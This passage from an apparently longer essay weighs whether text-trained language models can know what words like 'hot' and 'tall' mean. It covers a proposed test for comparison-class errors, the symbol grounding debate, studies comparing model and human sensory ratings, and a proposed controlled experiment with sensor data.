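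error = (model's standard − people's standard) / standard deviation of the class

An error of 3 °C then counts for more with baths, which vary little, than with coffee. A second score measures whether the standard moves far enough between two classes:

shift = (model's standard for Seville − model's standard for Belfast) / (people's standard for Seville − people's standard for Belfast)

Suppose people start calling afternoons hot at 23 °C in Belfast and 36 °C in Seville, a difference of 13 °C, and a model starts at 25 °C and 33 °C, a difference of 8 °C. The shift is then 8/13, or about 0.6. A shift of 1 means that the model moves the standard as far as people do, and 0 means that it uses the same standard in both cities.

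The five questions together can separate the three causes. In this example with invented numbers, all three models start at 27 °C when the question doesn't state the class:

| | People | Wrong values | Wrong class | Misplaced standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no class stated | 23 °C | 27 °C | 27 °C | 27 °C |
| Standard, class stated | 23 °C | 27 °C | 23 °C | 27 °C |
| Standard, class stated and temperatures supplied | 23 °C | 23 °C | 23 °C | 27 °C |
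| Estimated share of July afternoons that reach 27 °C | 2% | 15% | 2% | 2% |

The last row is needed because two errors can cancel out. A model that overestimates Belfast's temperatures and also applies "hot" too readily might start calling afternoons hot at 23 °C, as people do. Asking the model how many afternoons reach each temperature would reveal the first error, and giving it the real temperatures would reveal the second.

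The test should also cover "cold", "small" and "cheap", because code-davinci-002 did much worse with "weak" than with "strong". It should present one value at a time, because people adjust their standards to the other values they see. It should include some classes with no published threshold, since a model could answer correctly about Belfast by repeating the Met Office's definition of a heatwave. The human answers about Belfast should come from people who live there, because someone from Seville may never have thought of 23 °C as hot.

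## What the results show about meaning learned without perception

A model could pass every part of that test and, according to some philosophers and linguists, still not know what "hot" means. Their argument goes like this:

1. To know what "hot" means, one must connect the word to heat.
2. Only perception or action can make that connection.
3. Text-trained models neither perceive nor act.
4. Therefore, text-trained models don't know what "hot" means.

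The conclusion follows if the three premises are true, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used the name "symbol grounding problem" for the difficulty that definitions lead only to more words. A dictionary might define "hot" as "having a high temperature" and "temperature" as "how hot or cold something is", which won't help a reader who knows neither word. Harnad (2025), in *Language writ large*, argues that ChatGPT doesn't understand what it writes, because it lacks the direct connection between words and things that people get from their senses and movements.

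Harnad also allows for indirect grounding, in which people learn a word from a description in words they have already grounded. Someone who has felt heat and handled clay can learn what a kiln is from a single sentence. People also call the surface of the Sun hot though nobody has touched it, so Premise 2 can require only that the connection to heat starts with perception somewhere. On Harnad's view, a text-trained model has no such starting point.

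Harnad distinguishes two versions of the Turing test. In the first, a machine has to converse as well as a person does. In the second, it also has to deal with the physical world as well as a person does, so it would have to test the bath and add cold water, not just state that baths should be about 40 °C. Harnad adds that understanding a sentence feels like something, a further requirement that no test of a model's answers could check.

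Emily Bender and Alexander Koller reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate with them. They argue that a model can't learn meaning from text alone, because text contains the words but not the intentions. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, separates this claim about intentions from the claim about perception, since the two face different objections. A robot with a temperature sensor, for example, might perceive heat without intending to communicate anything.

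### Whether meaning needs a link to heat

Some philosophers reject premise 1 because they think a word gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other words and its role in reasoning. On this account, knowing what "hot" means is knowing that it is stronger than "warm", that hot water can scald skin and melt ice, and so on. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that models can learn such relations from text.

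Pavlick's example is "the first baby born on 1st July 2037", which readers understand although it doesn't yet refer to anyone. Harnad can easily reply that readers have already grounded "baby" and "born". Pavlick also cites a study in which no observable property seemed to affect what children thought made an animal a raccoon. This is a better objection to premise 1 in general, but it is weaker for "hot". Children may think a hidden essence makes an animal a raccoon, but a bath that feels hot and has a high temperature doesn't need any hidden property to be hot.

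Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) object in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that relations alone fit too many interpretations. For example, the rules for the word "and" also describe an electrical circuit that is on only when both inputs are on. Similarly, a model that had learned only an ordering, with A above B and B above C, might have learned about heat, loudness or price.

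Text contains much more than orderings, though. Anyone who reinterpreted "hot" as "loud" would also have to reinterpret "oven", "ice" and "thermometer" so that millions of recipes stayed true. Someone could probably still construct an interpretation that fitted every sentence, but perception would rule it out. This is the strongest reason for keeping premise 1.

Experiments on colour words give some idea of how much perception would have to add. Pavlick's laboratory gave language models a few examples linking words for colours or directions to the actual colours or directions, then tested them on other words. She compares the task to being lost in the woods, where someone who learns which way is north and east can work out south and west. The largest models did significantly better than chance, though far from perfectly. After seeing the primary and secondary colours and 54 shades of pink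 and red, a model could find the right word for distant colours such as navy.

These models had apparently learned from text how colours relate to each other, and a few examples were enough to attach some of the words to colours. This supports Pavlick's view that models can learn much of a word's meaning without perception, but it doesn't refute Harnad, because someone still had to supply the examples.

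A model might need even less help with temperature. *The Embodied Crossmodal Self Forms Language and Interaction* (2021) points out that a robot can't experience "hot" or "heavy" without sensors, and that it should understand that hot things can hurt living beings. A model can learn about this danger from the warnings on kettles. It can also learn from text which temperatures in degrees people call hot, so it might need only a thermometer reading in degrees to apply the word to a real bath.

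Whether a text-trained model can know what "hot" means therefore depends on what that knowledge includes. If it includes recognising heat by touch, premise 1 is true, and no experiment is needed to show that the model lacks it. If it means knowing which things are hot, how hot they are and what follows from that, a model can have some of this knowledge, and experiments can measure how much. Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, concludes more cautiously that if humanlike understanding depends on having a body, models trained on text alone can't understand language, at least in the way people do.

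### Borrowing words from other people

People often use words for things they have never encountered, which is a problem for premise 2. Pavlick gives the example of her grandmother, Jean Pavlick. Readers who have never met her can still refer to her because they learned her name from someone who had. A word can keep its reference as it passes from one person to another, and a model that learns "hot" from people who have felt heat could refer to heat in the same way.

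Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe and reply to a similar argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. A student named Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which was actually proved by Gödel. When Lucy repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, even though she had never heard of him and her only belief about him is wrong. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that she can refer to him because she got the name from a community that uses it for him, and that language models get their words in the same way.

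Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a word requires an intention to use it as other people do. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. The owner then isn't using the name to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that they have no clear argument that models can have this intention, but they see no clear argument against it either.

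Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model could refer to something while knowing almost nothing about it, as Lucy does with Peano. It might use "hot" to refer to heat because English speakers do, and still give 80 °C as the right temperature for a bath. Borrowing the word's reference from those speakers would make the model's sentence about baths false instead of meaningless, but it wouldn't give the model any knowledge of how hot baths are.

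### What blind people know about size and colour

People blind from birth provide a test of premise 2, because they learn colour words without seeing colour. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people born with limited vision understood colour concepts much as sighted people did.

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny asked people to order animals by size and height, and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The 20 participants who were blind from birth agreed substantially with sighted people on everything except colour.

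Colour was also the property that sighted people found easiest to put into words. If the blind participants had mainly remembered descriptions such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best on colour. Their answers suggested that they instead inferred an animal's appearance from other facts, such as what kind of animal it was and where it lived. A language model could make the same inferences. Such inferences made the results of probes hard to interpret, but they are also an ordinary way for people to know things.

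The results show that people can learn a good deal about size without sight, though they may still need other senses. Someone who is blind can pick up a cat or walk round a horse and use that experience to imagine an elephant. Harnad could therefore explain the results as indirect grounding that starts from touch.

For "hot", the closest equivalent would be people who have never been able to feel temperature, a rare condition. Even they can see steam, get burned and watch other people pull their hands away. No human has learned a language from text alone, so evidence from people can show that meaning can be learned without one of the senses, but not that it can be learned without any of them.

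### Ratings of sights, smells and actions

Language models can be trained without input from any of the senses. Xu and colleagues asked four models to rate about 4,442 words and compared the results with ratings from large groups of people. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images.

The ratings covered 18 features. Seven were not directly about the senses or movement, such as how good or bad a thing is and how large. Six were about the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it. The last five were about actions with different parts of the body.

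People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with individual people as well as those people agreed with each other. Across the four models, 16 of the 28 comparisons for non-sensory features showed no sign of the model falling short, compared with 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions. The six for the senses and actions all came from GPT-4.

For the two OpenAI models, the table shows the correlation between each model's ratings and people's average ratings. The figures come from *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study.

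| Feature | GPT-3.5 (text only) | GPT-4 (text and images) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory features (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and actions (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| How easy a thing is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| How much people experience it by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| How much people experience it with the feet or legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that language alone represents sensory knowledge poorly and that a considerable amount of sensory and physical experience seems essential. This would support premise 2. But they also suggest that the models may score low on actions because people rarely describe their movements in writing. In that case the weakness would come from reporting bias, and better text could correct it.

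The result for size supports premise 2 least. GPT-3.5's ratings of size agreed with individual people's ratings slightly better than those people agreed with each other, although PaLM did worse. The study counts size as non-sensory because the question doesn't mention a particular sense. The ratings were on a simple numerical scale and covered abstract words such as "justice", so a good score doesn't mean that GPT-3.5 knew anything's size in metres.

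The 18 features did not include temperature. The closest was how much people experience a thing by touch, and a model could score an oven correctly on that without knowing whether ovens are hot. The study is therefore better evidence about whether models know which senses people use than about whether they know what people perceive with them.

### Improving sensory ratings with more text

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tested whether a model could improve at such ratings without new perception. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of English words, using only words and numbers, with no sights or sounds.

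The researchers then used the model's ratings for the senses and actions to calculate how similar each pair of words was, and correlated these similarities with people's. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72 after training. When the model was trained on Dutch ratings instead, the correlation for English words rose to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model also improved on actions, from 0.11 to 0.35.

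Training on more ratings helped the model a lot, which suggests that perception isn't necessary for this task. The model may already have had the information and needed the training only to learn how to use the rating scale, or it may have learned general rules about which kinds of word involve which senses. The improvement across languages suggests that it learned more than individual answers. But a version that Wu and colleagues trained on questions and answers instead of ratings improved much less, and on 5 of the 11 features it did no better than the original.

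GPT-4o-mini can process images as well as text, but before the extra training, its ratings of how much people experience things by sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's own ratings. This makes it harder to attribute GPT-4's much better score in the study by Xu and colleagues to images. It also suggests that the method of asking can hide much of what a model has learned.

The ratings in the training data still came from people who could see, hear and touch. A supporter of the grounding argument can say the model borrowed the results of their perception, as Lucy borrowed Peano's name. But if a model can borrow results this well, we can't tell from its good ratings whether it has any grounding of its own.

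### Objects measured against the body

Premise 3 is true by definition for a text-trained model, but the model may still have access to what people perceive. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study by Xu and colleagues, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how deeply sensory experience is embedded in language. They argue that if it is deeply embedded, the boundary between language and sensory experience becomes blurred. For example, people had to taste the coffee in the study by Ristenpart and colleagues, but anyone can now read that many tasters found it too hot at 71 °C.

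Feng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Body size as a metric for the affordable world*, tested whether language models reflect the size of the human body. They first asked 528 people which of 24 objects they could use for each of 14 actions, such as sitting, grasping and throwing. They counted two objects as similar if people chose similar actions for them.

Objects of neighbouring sizes usually allowed similar actions, but the similarity fell to around zero in one case, between a group averaging 77 cm across and the next group, averaging 146 cm. People mostly grasp, hold or throw the smaller objects, and sit or stand on the larger ones. The boundary is close to the size of the human body.

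Another 100 people answered while imagining that they were as small as a cat or as large as an elephant. The boundary moved to smaller objects when people imagined being cat-sized. It seemed to move to larger ones when they imagined being elephant-sized, but that result was not statistically significant. People seem to use the body as a standard for dividing objects into those small enough to handle and those too large.

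Feng and colleagues then gave the object names to four models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed a dip in similarity in the same place as people, but a shallower one. BERT and GPT-2 showed no reliable dip. The researchers conclude that a model can derive the boundary from language alone.

The evidence for this is weak. GPT-4's dip only just reached statistical significance, and GPT-4 had also learned from images. GPT-3.5 hadn't, and its dip fell just short of significance. Neither model showed a significant rise in similarity beyond the boundary, so similarity may have dropped at that point without recovering. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 direct questions but used word probabilities to test BERT and GPT-2, which may have underestimated what the older models had learned.

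When asked what size a body made for it should be, GPT-4 suggested about 168 cm. Feng and colleagues speculate that the model has acquired a "virtual body schema" from human language. A simpler explanation is that an average adult's height is the obvious answer. A better test would ask the models to answer as a cat or an elephant, as the human participants did. If a model's boundary moved with the imagined body's size, the model would be using the relation between body size and object size rather than just repeating what people usually do with chairs.

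### What a word brings to mind

A model may also leave out a word's sensory or emotional associations even when it can identify them. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested this with 21 models. In one experiment, the models rated how strongly each of 751 nouns related to 14 topics, including colour, emotion and time. In another, they listed four associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice".

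The researchers sorted the items on these lists into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social matters, and associations between words. They checked whether a model used each category for the same nouns as people did. The table gives the correlations with people's answers and an estimate of how well two groups of people would agree.

| Task | Best model | Two groups of people |
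|---|---|---|
| Rating the nouns | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Listing what comes to mind | 0.38 | 0.97 |

The two tasks used different sets of words, but the gap remained on the 93 words in both. On those words, the models reached 78% of the human level in the ratings and 32% in the lists. About a third of the things people listed were emotions or other internal states. The models listed far fewer of these and relied more on associations between words. Larger models gave better ratings, but their lists were no more like people's.

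Lack of variety in each model's answers probably isn't the main cause of the gap. Each human list combined answers from ten people, while each model's list came from ten attempts by the same model. But when Chlapanis and colleagues pooled the answers of all 21 models, the correlation rose only to 0.39. Instruction tuning may explain part of the gap, since the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3 8B scored 0.45 and the tuned version scored 0.36 with the same prompt.

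This result is awkward for people who reject premise 1. If a word's meaning lies in its role in thinking, that role includes the thoughts the word prompts, and by this measure a model's "justice" differs from a person's. The difference looks much smaller in the ratings, because the rating task specifies which associations to consider. Similarly, the models in the calorie experiment had learned the energy content of a food but didn't always use it.

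The nouns in the listing experiment were all abstract, though, so the gap is weak evidence about a word like "hot". Justice has no temperature or weight for a model to get right, and there is no correct list of the things it should bring to mind.

### Does a model's "tall" mean anything?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue, without relying on perception, that a model's words have no meaning because the model has no intentions. One of their examples uses the gradable adjective "tall". Sita says, "Malik is quite tall," about a five-year-old boy who is 130 cm tall. This is true if she is comparing him with other boys his age and false if she is comparing him with people in general. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, her intention settles which comparison class she means. A language model has no such intention, so nothing settles what the same sentence means when a model produces it.

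They make one exception, for a model that is "piggy-backing on an antecedent user prompt". If a user asks whether Malik is tall for a five-year-old and the model replies that he is tall, the user has already supplied the comparison class. This exception covers a large share of ordinary use and most of the experiments on adjectives in context, in which the researchers chose the adjective and usually described what to compare.

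The argument from "tall" applies only when neither the user nor the model states the comparison class. If a user gives Malik's age and height and asks for a description, the model might write that he is "tall for his age". That phrase states the class, so the class doesn't depend on anyone's intention. The argument does apply when a model begins a story with "It was a hot day", because the sentence doesn't state the class.

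Even then, a speaker's intentions may not settle what a sentence means. Someone who says it's warm may not have decided whether to compare the day with other days this week or with other days in March. Tessler and Goodman found that listeners work out a comparison class from what would be worth saying and from how people usually name things. If these clues are enough for a vague human remark, it isn't obvious why they can't also settle what a model's sentence means.

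Hattiangadi and Schoubye would answer that listeners only pretend that the model meant something. They compare the model's output to an ant's trail that happens to spell out an English sentence, which people can read even though the ant hasn't said anything.

A more serious problem is that the exception conflicts with their reply to Mandelkern and Linzen. There they insist that a speaker can borrow a meaning only by intending to, and that models can't form such an intention. Yet the exception allows a user's intention to give a model's "tall" a comparison class, even though the model has no intentions of its own. They should either drop the exception or explain why, if a user can supply at least part of the meaning of a model's words, the wider community can't supply the rest.

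They could drop the exception and keep their conclusion, since they argue that all of a model's words are meaningless. But the example of "tall" would then add little to their argument, which would depend entirely on whether models lack intentions.

Their case for this is partly mistaken. They say a model encodes "bat" in the same way whether the word refers to an animal or a piece of sports equipment. This is true only of the model's first step, which looks up a fixed list of numbers for the word. Later steps combine these numbers with information from the surrounding words, so the activations for "bat" differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket.

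They also define the relevant intentions modestly, as connections between internal representations and behaviour that a speaker need not be able to describe. Researchers can look for such connections in a model. Pavlick describes an experiment that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine in a model's stored information, after which the model's predictions about his career changed to match.

Researchers could use the same method on comparison classes. They could look for activations that differ between a model calling a day warm for winter and calling it warm for the year, swap them, and see whether the model's temperature estimate changes. If the estimate changed, the model would have an internal state that represented the comparison class and influenced what it wrote. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still object that this state represented only patterns among words, but that objection would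 again be about grounding.

Their conclusion does not affect whether a model's advice about baths is accurate. They accept that people can gain knowledge by interpreting a model's output as if it had meaning. Someone who reads that 50 °C is too hot for a bath can avoid a burn, whether or not the model meant anything by "hot".

### Models that have also seen pictures

Experiments on text-trained models are becoming harder to run, because most leading models now learn from images too. Chlapanis and colleagues point out that the leading models have no text-only counterparts to compare them with. If a model trained on both text and images knows the height of a microwave, it may have learned it from product descriptions, photographs or both. Its success therefore isn't evidence that text is enough, and premise 3 doesn't straightforwardly apply to it.

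Researchers have compared the nearest available pairs instead, with mixed results:

- Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on features related to vision. How closely a feature was related to vision explained about 70% of the differences in improvement. For Gemini and PaLM, it explained only 26%.
- Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep is Love in LLMs' Hearts?*, compared image-trained models with the text-only models on which they were built. They tested "semantic size", which also applies to abstract words, so that "love" is large and "hush" is small. The image-trained models chose metaphors more like people's, and probes could classify sizes more accurately from their activations.
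- Chlapanis and colleagues compared two text-only Qwen3 models with image-trained versions of the same size. The text-only versions gave ratings closer to people's in both cases, with correlations of 0.70 against 0.52 for the larger pair and 0.51 against 0.46 for the smaller.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of images. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and OpenAI hasn't published the details. Yao and colleagues compared pairs that shared a text-only model, which is a better starting point, but the image-trained version had also had further training. Their conclusion that language alone can't fully produce human cognition goes well beyond what a test of metaphors can establish. Chlapanis and colleagues acknowledge that the Qwen3 pairs may also differ in their training data and methods. VEC's comparison has a further problem, because it used different tests for the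 text-trained and vision-trained models.

Pavlick explains that a proper comparison would require training two models on identical text, giving only one of them some form of grounding, and comparing them with each other as well as with people. Most studies compare a text-trained model only with people, so if the model does worse, the cause could be a lack of perception or any other difference between a person and a language model.

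Pavlick's laboratory tried such a comparison using cooking videos and found no measurable difference between the two models. She doesn't count this as evidence against grounding, because the videos used a narrow range of language and the researchers may have chosen a poor way of combining words and pictures.

Even a perfect comparison of this kind would only partly test the argument about "hot". A picture can show steam, ice or a red-hot poker, but it can't show whether a bath is 40 °C or 50 °C. If images improved a model's knowledge of temperature, they would probably do so by supplying more clues, as additional text might. A test of premise 2 would need a grounded model with a temperature sensor.

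A fairer experiment would train four models of the same design on the same text, and give three of them additional data about the same set of baths, drinks and ovens:

| Model | Additional training data | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | Knowledge learned from the original text |
| B | Sensor readings matched to the objects | The effect of sensing temperature |
| C | The same readings, shuffled between the objects | The effect of extra training alone |
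| D | The same readings, written out as sentences | The effect of the information alone |

All four models would then answer the same written questions about objects that were not in the additional data, so the method of testing would not favor any of them. If B did better than C, the readings would have helped, and not just the additional training. The comparison between B and D is the most relevant to premise 2. If D did as well as B, the sensor would have added nothing that sentences couldn't. If B did better, even though both had received the same temperatures, that would be good evidence that a model can learn something about "hot" from sensing that it doesn't learn from text.

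Harnad would want a further test, since written questions check only a machine's ability to converse. Researchers could connect each of the four models to the same robot and thermometer and ask it to run a hot but safe bath. A model that had learned from text what temperature to aim for might need only a little practice using the taps.
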